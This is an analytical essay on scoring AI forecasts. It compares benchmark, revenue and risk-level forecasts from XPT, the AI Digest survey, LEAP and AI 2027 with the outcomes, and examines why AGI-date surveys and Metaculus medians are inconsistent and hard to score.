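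The skill score depends heavily on the choice of reference. In the year with three doublings, a reference of no change would have an error of 3 doublings, so the 7-month forecaster's CRPS of 0.95 would give him a skill of 0.68, even though he was wrong by 1.3 doublings. Against a reference that simply continues a 7-month trend, his skill would be only 0.26, and only because he allowed for some uncertainty. Whether real forecasters beat such trends has to be checked against their resolved forecasts.

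This method doesn't work for AGI dates. Persistence predicts "no AGI" every year and has always been right, so its score is 0 and the formula divides by zero. There is also no historical rate of AGI arrivals to use as climatology. An evaluator could invent a reference, but that choice would determine the result. If the reference were a constant 5% chance a year, the 2% forecaster would have a skill of 0.61 on the log score after five years without AGI. If it were 1% a year, his skill would be −1.01.

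Comparing forecasters with one another avoids the need for an outside reference. Metaculus's Peer score is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question. Metaculus recommends it because it compensates for question difficulty. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), which reports on a large tournament, standardised Brier scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for each question and day. According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), the AI forecasting benchmark ForecastBench adjusts Brier scores by an estimate of each question's difficulty.

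Peer scores and standardised scores help identify good forecasters, but they can't show which kind of question people forecast better. Peer scores on any question add up to zero, so the average score is 0 for both AGI forecasters and horizon forecasters, however badly either group did.

### A matched comparison

A fair experiment would change only the form of the question. An organiser could choose a capability and randomly assign half the participants to forecast how far AI will have got by the end of 2027, 2028 and 2029, and the other half to forecast when AI will reach each of several levels. Both sets of answers imply values of $P(x,t)$, the probability that AI has reached level $x$ by time $t$. The organiser could therefore use the Brier score to score both groups on the same events, such as AI reaching the 8-hour level by the end of 2028.

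Before anyone made a forecast, the organiser would have to fix the version of each benchmark, the harness and the source used to resolve it, and include a trend forecast as a reference. The levels should be set so that AI reaches some during the study and misses others. Cells from the same capability are correlated, so the statistical test should treat each capability, rather than each cell, as one observation. The simulation with 100 questions suggests that a study with a dozen benchmarks would detect only a very large difference between the formats.

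Bosse and colleagues gave AI forecasters the same questions with and without a step that breaks each question into smaller ones. The step improved the Brier score significantly, from 0.141 to 0.132. An organiser could use AI forecasters to compare graded and single-date questions in the same way, cheaply and on hundreds of targets, although people might respond to the formats differently.

Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. LEAP's matched pair of questions about 80% time horizons comes closest, but both questions cover the same capability, so they will amount to one observation even after both resolve. A larger version could include dates for 8-hour tasks and other near milestones, but it couldn't include AGI. It would measure how much the date format worsens scores at short range, but not the extra difficulty of forecasting decades ahead.

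## How accurate graded forecasts have been

No matched comparison with single AGI dates is available, so the evidence comes from exercises that scored only graded forecasts. One-year forecasts were fairly close on most benchmarks, while three-year forecasts underestimated progress. Some forecasts overestimated AI's effects on the world, and others underestimated them.

### Three years ahead

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which participants also forecast Nick Bostrom's verdict on AGI, ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised it, rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Its 172 questions covered AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and similar subjects, and 38 had resolved by mid-2025.

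Three of those were about AI's scores on benchmarks for language models: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Another was about the year in which AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reports how much probability each group had given to what happened:

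| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A single low figure proves little. These are presumably probabilities that AI would do at least as well as it did, and a well-calibrated forecaster will see a result in the top tenth of her distribution one time in ten. Three low figures together are more telling. The superforecasters' probabilities for the three benchmarks add up to 0.366. If the three results were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would get a total that low with a probability of

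$$\frac{0.366^3}{3!} \approx 0.8\%.$$

The same formula gives 12% for the domain experts' total of 0.899. The true chances are higher for both groups, because general progress in language models drove all three scores. So the superforecasters very probably expected too little progress, while the experts may just have been unlucky.

The calculation leaves out the Olympiad because that question could resolve by mid-2025 only if AI won gold early. If AI had failed, the question would still be open and wouldn't be among the 38. Because of this censoring, including the question in the average favours people who expected fast progress. The Olympiad was also the only one of the four questions for which participants forecast a date, and the one on which both groups did worst. But one question isn't enough to show that the date format caused the poor forecasts, especially as a gold medal has no intermediate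 scores that could reveal a trend.

The experts' lead on AI didn't extend to the tournament as a whole. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, about the gap between a median forecaster and a slightly above-average one. On climate technology, the experts were further off than the superforecasters. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected more from the technology than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology, so the AI results are weak evidence that specialists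 forecast better.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change forecast, but it did not beat the trend forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the mix of questions, many of which were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. A no-change forecast would have missed the rise in benchmark scores, so we can infer little from the comparison across all 38 questions about how participants did against the algorithms on AI.

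### One year ahead

In the AI Digest survey, 421 people forecast how far AI would get by the end of 2025. They answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 and could skip any question. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result | Skill over no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
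| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.73 |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 |

The last column, which Epoch AI doesn't give, scores each median as a single-number forecast against a forecast of no change. All five medians comfortably beat the no-change forecast, which is impressive for benchmarks that were mostly less than a year old.

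However, the skill figures depend heavily on the starting score. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and using o3's disputed 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified as the starting score lowers the median forecast's skill on that benchmark from 0.73 to 0.23.

A trend would be a harder baseline to beat, but people would have had trouble agreeing on which trend to use. Binksmith and colleagues told respondents that the best OSWorld score had been about 12% in April 2024 and had reached 24.5% by the time of the survey. A straight line through those two points gives 43% at the end of 2025, while doubling every eight months gives 69%. The median forecast of 60% was closer to the actual score than the straight-line estimate, but not as close as the doubling estimate.

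The FrontierMath median was almost exactly right because the errors of two groups of forecasters happened to cancel. Before o3, the best score was 2%. OpenAI then reported 24% for o3, less than two months after the benchmark came out. The median forecast from before the announcement was around 30 points too low, and the median from after it was around 10 points too high. (Epoch AI writes "30%" and "10%" but seems to mean percentage points, since o3's 24% had already passed the earlier median.) The later group also started from an inflated number, because the 24% came from OpenAI's own tests, whereas Epoch AI's tests, which decided the result, gave o3 at most 18.7%.

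Respondents did worst on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. Of the few dozen people who explained their forecasts, some argued that the benchmark was hard instead of extrapolating its trend. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores, which might attract scrutiny. The organisers had also given everyone an out-of-date starting score. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents who considered companies' incentives forecast too high a score because they expected companies to tune their models for a benchmark that features so prominently in product announcements. On RE-Bench, some people forecast scores above 1.82, the average of the theoretical maximums that the organisers had listed for its tasks.

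Some respondents also gave 80% intervals, ranges that should contain the result four times out of five. About 87% of these intervals contained the result for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 86% for OSWorld, 77% for FrontierMath and 70% for Cybench. Overall, about 81% of the 684 intervals contained the result, very close to the 80% expected. This is weaker evidence of calibration than it seems, because the intervals cover only five results. Also, fewer than two in five respondents to these questions gave a usable interval, and those who did may have been the more careful forecasters.

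### Risk levels, revenue and public concern

The same respondents estimated whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models.

| Risk area | Change of level | Median probability | Outcome in Epoch AI's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
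| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | None, as OpenAI deleted the category |

The crowd's average Brier score on the three resolved questions is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Without the weapons question, which the organisers had at first expected to resolve as ambiguous, the average improves to 0.14. With so few questions, whether the crowd did better than always answering 50% depends on how one disputed question was resolved.

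On weapons, many forecasters had argued that models were unlikely to help experts develop truly novel threats, and Epoch AI's author thinks they were right. But a model could also meet OpenAI's definition of "high" by giving meaningful help to someone with only basic training in biology or a similar field, and GPT-5.2 seems to have done so. Epoch AI mentions another study from 2025 in which superforecasters and biology experts also drastically underestimated how much AI would help.

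Respondents were least accurate on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of their 80% intervals contained the actual figure. Some may have forecast revenue for the whole year, which would be lower than annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve). But of the 33 who explained their answers, nine clearly meant annualised revenue and only two clearly meant the full year.

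An old starting figure did more damage. The survey gave revenue of $4.7 billion, which used a number for OpenAI from August 2024. Epoch AI's later estimate for the end of that year is $6.4 billion. The result was 1.9 times the forecast, and this factor splits into two parts:

$$\frac{30.4}{16} \approx \underbrace{\frac{6.4}{4.7}}_{1.36} \times \underbrace{\frac{30.4/6.4}{16/4.7}}_{1.40}.$$

The first part of the miss is the error in the starting figure, and the second is the forecasters' own error about growth. They expected revenue to multiply by 3.4, and it multiplied by about 4.8. By this calculation, nearly half of the miss came from the survey materials. Applying their growth estimate to the correct starting figure would have given a forecast of about $22 billion, which is still too low but respectable.

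By contrast, forecasters overestimated public concern. In Gallup's monthly polls, about 0.4% of Americans had named computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 2%, but the result was about 0.6%, so a forecast of no change would have been much closer. Epoch AI's author suspects that forecasters picked a small round number without thinking hard about it.

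Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, made the same pattern of errors. She wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she overestimated nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath and underestimated revenue, which she expected to be about $17 billion. She noted that this is the opposite of the conventional wisdom that people underestimate benchmarks and overestimate how useful AI will be.

Forecasts about governments' responses are also hard to score, because a small detail of wording can decide whether an event counts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a survey round of LEAP, the institute's expert panel, that closed on 10 June. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government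 suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute ruled that this didn't count, because Anthropic had already released them. Forecasters who expected governments to act soon therefore get no credit for the suspension, even though they were largely right.

### Forecasts for 2026 that already look low

LEAP's panelists made their forecast of METR's 80% time horizon between 20 April and 11 May 2026, when the longest horizon was 1.5 hours. For the end of the year, the median expert expected 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results, with a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. Measured in doublings, that was 89% of the growth that the median expert expected by the end of December, with more than seven months to go. (Naam puts the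 same model at about 4 hours, which would already exceed all three medians.)

The experts could have done better by extending the trend. Their forecast of growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months implies a doubling about every 7 months. In January, METR estimated that 50% horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. If 80% horizons grow at that rate, they would reach about 5.8 hours by the end of 2026. The experts may have expected a slowdown, or many of them may not have calculated what the trend implied.

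The experts' answer to the matching date question implies even slower progress. The median expert gave a 50% chance that a model would manage 8-hour tasks by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 hours is 1.2 doublings, which would take about nine months at the pace the experts implied for 2026, so models would get there in the autumn of 2027. The 2030 date implies that horizons will double only about every two and a half to three years after 2026. The superforecasters' median date, 2028, is less extreme but also later than their own short-term forecast suggests.

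Some of this gap may be deliberate, because a forecaster can reasonably expect progress to slow, and the date question's wording sets a slightly harder target. The medians also come from different people's distributions, and a group's medians don't have to be consistent with each other. But the gap is large enough that the question format might also contribute. People asked to name a year may rely on a general feeling that hard things take until 2030, instead of looking at the latest measurement as they do when asked about the next eight months.

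LEAP's forecast of programming scores failed faster. In a wave from 20 November to 20 December 2025, panelists forecast the best accuracy AI would achieve on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, published soon after the wave closed, reports that GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%. The 2026 question will therefore resolve at 33% or more, and AI reached the level expected for 2030 about five years early.

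The size of this miss depends on very few problems. A reader commented that the set had only 15 hard problems, so GPT-5.2's 33% means it solved five. When the panelists answered, the top four models had each solved one, for a combined total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 therefore solved two more than those models had together. The 95% interval around 5 out of 15 runs from about 15% to 58%, so even the low end is above the experts' 14%.

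Forecasters should also have allowed for luck. The question resolves on the best score, and the best of many noisy scores is usually higher than the best model would average over repeated tests. Suppose ten models each have a 20% chance of solving any given problem. If their results are independent, there is an 83% chance that at least one solves five or more out of 15. In practice, models tend to solve the same problems, so the effect is smaller, but a forecast of 14% made almost no allowance for it.

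Cotra set down her own numbers for the end of 2026 in January, with 20th and 80th percentiles for most of them:

| Quantity | Latest value in January | 20th percentile | Median | 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest METR 50% time horizon | 4 h 49 min | 15 h | 24 h | About 40 h |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 154 | – | 169 | – |
| Annualised December revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.5 billion | $60 billion | $110 billion | $300 billion |
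| Americans who name technology as the top problem | 1% | 1% | 2% | 7% |
| Optimists about AI minus pessimists | +4.4 points | −10 | +4 | +8 |

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores on 37 benchmarks. Her forecast for it simply extends the recent growth of 15.5 points a year, so it can't show much skill over the trend even if it turns out to be exact. Her revenue range is much wider, as it should be after the miss in 2025. (She describes the median as roughly a fivefold increase, but $110 billion is 3.6 times $30.5 billion, and five times would be about $150 billion.)

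Her horizon forecast implies a doubling about every five months. In August she wrote on Planned Obsolescence that by early March it already seemed "clearly too conservative" to her. METR's later estimate of "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview is above her 20th percentile, but because it is a lower bound, it doesn't show whether AI had passed her median. She was probably right that the forecast was too low, since AI had made so much of the forecast progress so early in the year, but METR's numbers up to May weren't enough to score it as wrong.

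Censoring biases all of these early results, because a forecast can prove too low as soon as a record passes it, but can't prove too high until the closing date. The final results for 2026 will be a fairer test, and may include forecasts that were much too high but drew no attention during the year.

### A scenario graded by its authors

AI 2027 is a detailed scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. It contains many numerical predictions along the way. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the ones for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Both work at the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario.

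They estimated a pace multiplier for each prediction. A multiplier of 1 means progress was on schedule, and 0.5 means it was half as fast as in the scenario. This gives partial credit for a prediction that comes true late, which a yes/no score would count as wrong. Their aggregate was about 0.65, so something that takes 12 months in the scenario takes about 18 in reality. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace.

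Lifland and Kokotajlo found an aggregate pace between 0.58 and 0.66 when they aggregated predictions by category. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84, because some categories contain more predictions than others. They think this second method is a worse indicator. In July 2026 they added that the pace was more like 0.75, based on a preliminary analysis of newer data.

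In the scenario, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence takes all of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that progress at 0.65 times the scenario's pace would move this step to between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 0.75 times the pace, the same calculation gives roughly August 2027 to December 2028. Both calculations assume a constant pace, but Lifland and Kokotajlo expected the pace to fall as growth in computing power and research staff slows, unless AI's own contribution to research makes up for this.

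The scenario predicted faster progress than occurred, whereas nearly every other forecast of AI capabilities over the same period was too slow or about right. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the three staff members of the same organisation who shared their names in the AI Digest survey came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. They did particularly well on Cybench and public concern, but each did worst on SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench, where, like the scenario, he expected more progress than there was.

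The pace multiplier of 0.65 or 0.75 applies to things the scenario's authors could count. Naam argues from his workplace data that the scenario overestimates the length of real research tasks AI can do, and by a much larger margin. If he is right, the multiplier for AI's practical usefulness in research is well below the benchmark multiplier.

### Why some forecasts did better

Lead time accounts for some of the difference, since a mistake about the pace of progress compounds. Suppose someone thinks that horizons double every 7 months, when they really double every 4.3. After one year her forecast is too low by a factor of about 2. After three years it is too low by a factor of about 9. (Scores with a maximum of 100% limit the damage, because even a very wrong forecast can't be off by more than the scale allows.)

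But lead time can't be the whole explanation, because LEAP's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro and the 80% horizon looked ahead about a year or less, yet were too low or seem likely to be. In an earlier experiment on benchmark forecasts between 2021 and 2023, cited by Sarma and colleagues, both AI experts and superforecasters also expected too little progress on MATH. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, but superforecasters were still too low.

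A visible trend seems to help forecasters when they use it. LiveCodeBench Pro had hardly any trend to extend, because each leading model had solved only one hard problem. METR's horizons showed a clear trend, but the median expert forecast shorter horizons than it implied. FrontierMath had no useful history before o3, and the forecasts made then were among the worst in the survey. The good one-year forecasts were mostly for benchmarks where scores had already started to rise but were still some way below the maximum.

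Forecasting AI's effects takes more steps than forecasting its capabilities, and each step adds error. A revenue forecast depends on how capable the models will be, how many customers they will attract and what those customers will pay. A forecast of a risk level depends on both what a model can do and how OpenAI will classify it. In 2025, forecasters underestimated revenue and the weapons risk but overestimated public concern, so no adjustment in a single direction, such as raising every forecast of impact, would have corrected all three. They had more data on benchmarks than on any of these, and Epoch AI suggests that collecting more real-world indicators would improve the forecasts.

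The AI Digest survey had no question about what fraction of a job AI will do, so we can't use its results to judge whether people can forecast that. Revenue is the nearest substitute, but not a close one, because a company can earn a lot from tools that people use alongside their normal work.

### Who chose the questions and who answered

The one-year and three-year forecasts also came from very different groups of people. AI Digest recruited mainly through X and its own newsletter. About 73% of its respondents said they had professional or academic experience with AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters gave a probability above 10% that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. People with these views were inclined to expect fast progress, which is what happened in 2025. The same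 group might have forecast badly in a year when AI stalled.

LEAP's experts, a broader group, underestimated progress even over short periods, so the choice of respondents may matter as much as the lead time. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most and AI experts somewhat less, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. By his rule of thumb, what those leaders predicted for six months ahead took six to 18 months. He also scored his own forecasts from March 2025, in which he had tried to extend the trend to the end of 2026, and found them too slow. Todd had argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, which gave him some reason to find others too cautious, though he was open about his own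 misses.

The people who chose the questions also had views. According to Epoch AI, the AI Digest survey helps track something like the worldview of AI 2027, in which AI speeds up AI research, leading to grave risks, so about half of the survey's questions were about benchmarks related to AI research. Eli Lifland helped create the survey, chose its scoring method and decided how its questions resolved. He also co-wrote both AI 2027 and its grading. Because of these roles, he kept his own forecasts anonymous on the leaderboard. Nothing suggests that he favoured one side, but an independent resolver would make the results more convincing, particularly for cases like the weapons question.

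Organisers also tend to pick benchmarks that are new, popular and easy to score. Companies work hard on popular benchmarks, and AI can practise most easily on tasks that are scored automatically. Cotra makes a similar point about her practical milestones for 2026, which AI seemed to be reaching 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She chose them partly because they were easy to specify, which she thinks made them disproportionately easy for AI. AI can therefore improve quickly on the chosen questions while improving more slowly at work that nobody has turned into a test.

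Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with separate records for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. If the same people forecast the same benchmarks at several lead times, organisers could separate the effect of lead time from differences between forecasters. Organisers could also publish a trend forecast before each tournament, which none of the AI exercises since 2024 seems to have done.

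## What can be known about the accuracy of AGI dates

No widely accepted AGI-date question has resolved, so nobody can score an AGI date. People also disagree about whether AGI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers, of whom 22.3% said that it does. In the view of those 23 researchers, every forecast of a later date is already wrong. A poll of 103 people is only a rough guide to the field.

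The remaining evidence is indirect. Researchers can look at old predictions, check whether people give the same date when the question is reworded, and track how the dates change over time. They can also check whether people who forecast benchmarks well give different AGI dates from those who don't.

### Old predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, some of them from the 1950s. They reduced each prediction to a single year, and more than a third of those years fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The predictions whose dates had already passed looked much like those still open, which suggests that predictors hadn't learned much from earlier failures.

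Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked like everyone else's. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, traced that finding to a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded how each person had arrived at a date, and the data had no column that separated experts from non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

The rest of the analysis measured how far ahead people predict AGI, not how accurate they are. Only predictions whose dates have passed can be judged. All of those failed, but they were also the ones with the earliest dates. People who publish a date for AGI may also be unusually excited about it.

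Survey dates for AGI have not moved back by one year every year, as they would if researchers always thought it was about 20 years away. Some recent surveys do place it 15 to 25 years away. The median date of LEAP's experts, 2050, was 24 years away when they gave it. But earlier medians were further off. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a 2012–2013 poll in which the median fell between 2040 and 2050, roughly 30 years ahead, for machines that could do most jobs as well as a typical person. In AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, the median was 45 years ahead for a stricter definition, and by the end of 2024 it was 18 years ahead.

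### Two dates for nearly the same event

AI Impacts' surveys provide the best evidence on consistency, because different random groups of researchers answered different versions of a question. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the 2022 and 2023 surveys in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One version was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every *task* people do, and another was about "full automation of labor", which covers every *occupation*.

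An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI. Respondents put it many decades later in every survey:

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
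| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain some of the gap. But both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption".

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they mention two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before estimating when full automation would happen, respondents had to give dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of a job that is very hard to automate will probably give a later date.

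The gap also puts a minimum on the error. If the two questions are about the same event, and it happens in year $T$, then

$$|T - 2047| + |T - 2116| \ge 69,$$

so at least one of the 2023 medians is wrong by 34.5 years or more. A forecaster with a very wide distribution could still be well calibrated after such a miss. But anyone who plans around the median year should know that a different wording could have moved it by most of a lifetime.

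From 2016 to 2022, the median date for HLMI moved one year earlier, while the median date for full automation moved 28 years later. Of the 18 individual tasks that researchers had dated in 2016, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys, although the HLMI date had moved earlier.

### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

Even when the definition is the same, the answer depends on whether respondents are asked for a number of years or a probability. In the fixed-probability wording, they give the number of years until the event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. In the fixed-year wording, they give the probability that it will happen within 10, 20 and, for HLMI, 40 years. Both wordings ask for points on the same curve, so the results should agree. In 2023, however, the 50% point for HLMI was 17 years away (about 2040) in the fixed-probability wording and 34 years away (about 2057)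 in the fixed-year wording. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw answers to the 2023 survey. These are the medians:

| Target | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 20 | 30% |
| Full automation of labor | 70 | 2% |

HLMI respondents who were asked for dates at fixed probabilities gave a 50% chance within 20 years, while those asked for probabilities at fixed years gave 30%. One possible reason is that the first group had to name a date for a 90% chance, even if they thought HLMI might never happen, whereas the second group could give a low probability for every year.

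The date also depends on the analyst's choices. Adamczewski pooled the task and occupation questions, took the median across respondents instead of the mean, and got a 50% date of 2073. The same survey can therefore support a headline date of 2047, 2073 or 2116. He recommends avoiding a single year and reporting that the median expert gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Experts also disagreed widely, and the middle half of them gave probabilities between 1% and 60% for 2048.

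Changes between surveys are more trustworthy than the dates themselves, because the surveys used the same wordings. The 13-year drop in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023 was statistically significant even among people who had answered the fixed-probability version, so researchers did come to expect HLMI sooner.

They have since moved it again. AI Impacts published its newest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. The new medians are 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for full automation, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). But the respondents answered in December 2024, 21 months before publication. About 10% of those invited responded. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample.

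The HLMI median has moved earlier in each of the last three surveys, by 1, 13 and 5 years. A well-calibrated forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of her next revision, because if she could, she would revise now. Three shifts are too few to prove a bias, especially since the respondents changed between surveys, but they are reason to suspect the 2024 date is still too late.

The survey's questions about individual tasks may provide a better test. In 2023, respondents also estimated when each of 39 tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment-processing website, would become feasible. They gave all but six at least a 50% chance of becoming feasible within ten years. AI Impacts randomly assigned the two wordings here too, so it could eventually check which one produced more accurate dates. Someone would have to judge whether each task was feasible, which the survey defines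 as one of the best-resourced labs being able to do it within a year if it chose to.

One of the longer-range answers already looks doubtful. Respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could develop publishable mathematical theorems, but by August 2026 Ajeya Cotra considered her own forecast about a publishable mathematics paper "beaten in spirit".

### A date that moved later while AI improved

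On Metaculus, forecasters can revise their dates whenever they like. The median for "weakly general AI", which requires a single system to pass four tests, has moved a great deal since the summer of 2025:

| Reading | Median date |
|---|---|
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 |
| October 2026 | 3 September 2027 |

In the eleven months to July 2026, the median AGI date moved 16 months later, while AI systems improved rapidly on benchmarks. By October it had moved almost a year earlier. Loss of confidence in AI is only one possible explanation for the later date seen when comparing just the first and third readings.

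Part of the shift comes from waiting. The version of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) from August 2025 put a quarter of the probability before 9 January 2026, half before 19 April 2027 and three-quarters before 5 June 2030. Interpolation between these dates gives about a 36% chance of arrival by late July 2026. Suppose that a forecaster held this view in August 2025 and learned nothing in the next eleven months except that no such system had appeared. Her new median would be where her old distribution reached

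$$0.36 + \frac{1 - 0.36}{2} = 0.68,$$

which is around the middle of 2029. The actual median in July 2026 was about ten months earlier than that. So the crowd could have been encouraged by AI's progress and still have moved its date later. (In practice the effect of waiting is weaker, because the rules allow a later ruling that some existing system already qualified.)

The odd criteria make waiting more important, because higher scores in programming or mathematics don't bring the date closer if the remaining obstacle is an Atari game that nobody is trying to beat. A second Metaculus question, which uses a harder definition of general AI that includes robotics, supports this explanation. Very few of its forecasters expected it to resolve by 2026. In October 2025, the page for Anthony's question listed the harder question's median as June 2033. By July 2026 that median was October 2032, eight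 months earlier, while the median for the weak version had moved ten months later. If the crowd had simply become more pessimistic about AI, both dates should have moved later.

New respondents could explain some of the movement, but probably not all of it. The weak-AI question had 1,674 forecasters in August 2025 and about 1,800 the following July. Even if every newcomer had been certain of a date after August 2028, adding them with equal weight would have moved the median by less than six months. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, though, so a minority of active forecasters can move the median further. That may also be why the median shifted six months over a two-month period in 2025.

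LEAP avoids this problem when the same panelists answer a question twice. In mid-2025 and again in the spring of 2026, they estimated AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 9 is a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Both groups came to expect more from AI during much of the period when the Metaculus date was moving later.

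The experts' AGI dates remain far from Metaculus's. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the experts gave a median of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. A panelist who shared those dates but gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 would have an unconditional median of about 2057. If 2039 passes without AGI, that will hardly count against her forecast, since she gave AGI only a 20% chance of arriving by then.

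Sarma and colleagues argue that the general shift towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. This agreement is some evidence, but the methods are less independent than they look, because the researchers who answered AI Impacts' 2023 survey and the people forecasting on Metaculus had all seen ChatGPT.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs

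If AGI dates can't be scored, forecasters' accuracy on other questions might still help us decide whose dates to trust. The 2022 XPT tournament was partly meant to test this approach for long-term risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* divides participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compares the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

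This is fairly weak evidence about AGI dates. The long-run estimates were of catastrophes, and only a few of the 38 questions were about AI. Luck also hides real relationships. Suppose that the true correlation between forecasting skill and some belief about risk is 0.3, but only a quarter of the variation in scores comes from skill. The expected correlation in the data is then

$$0.3 \times \sqrt{0.25} = 0.15,$$

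which is about the smallest that a study of 169 people can distinguish from zero. The XPT makes a strong relationship unlikely but leaves room for a modest one.

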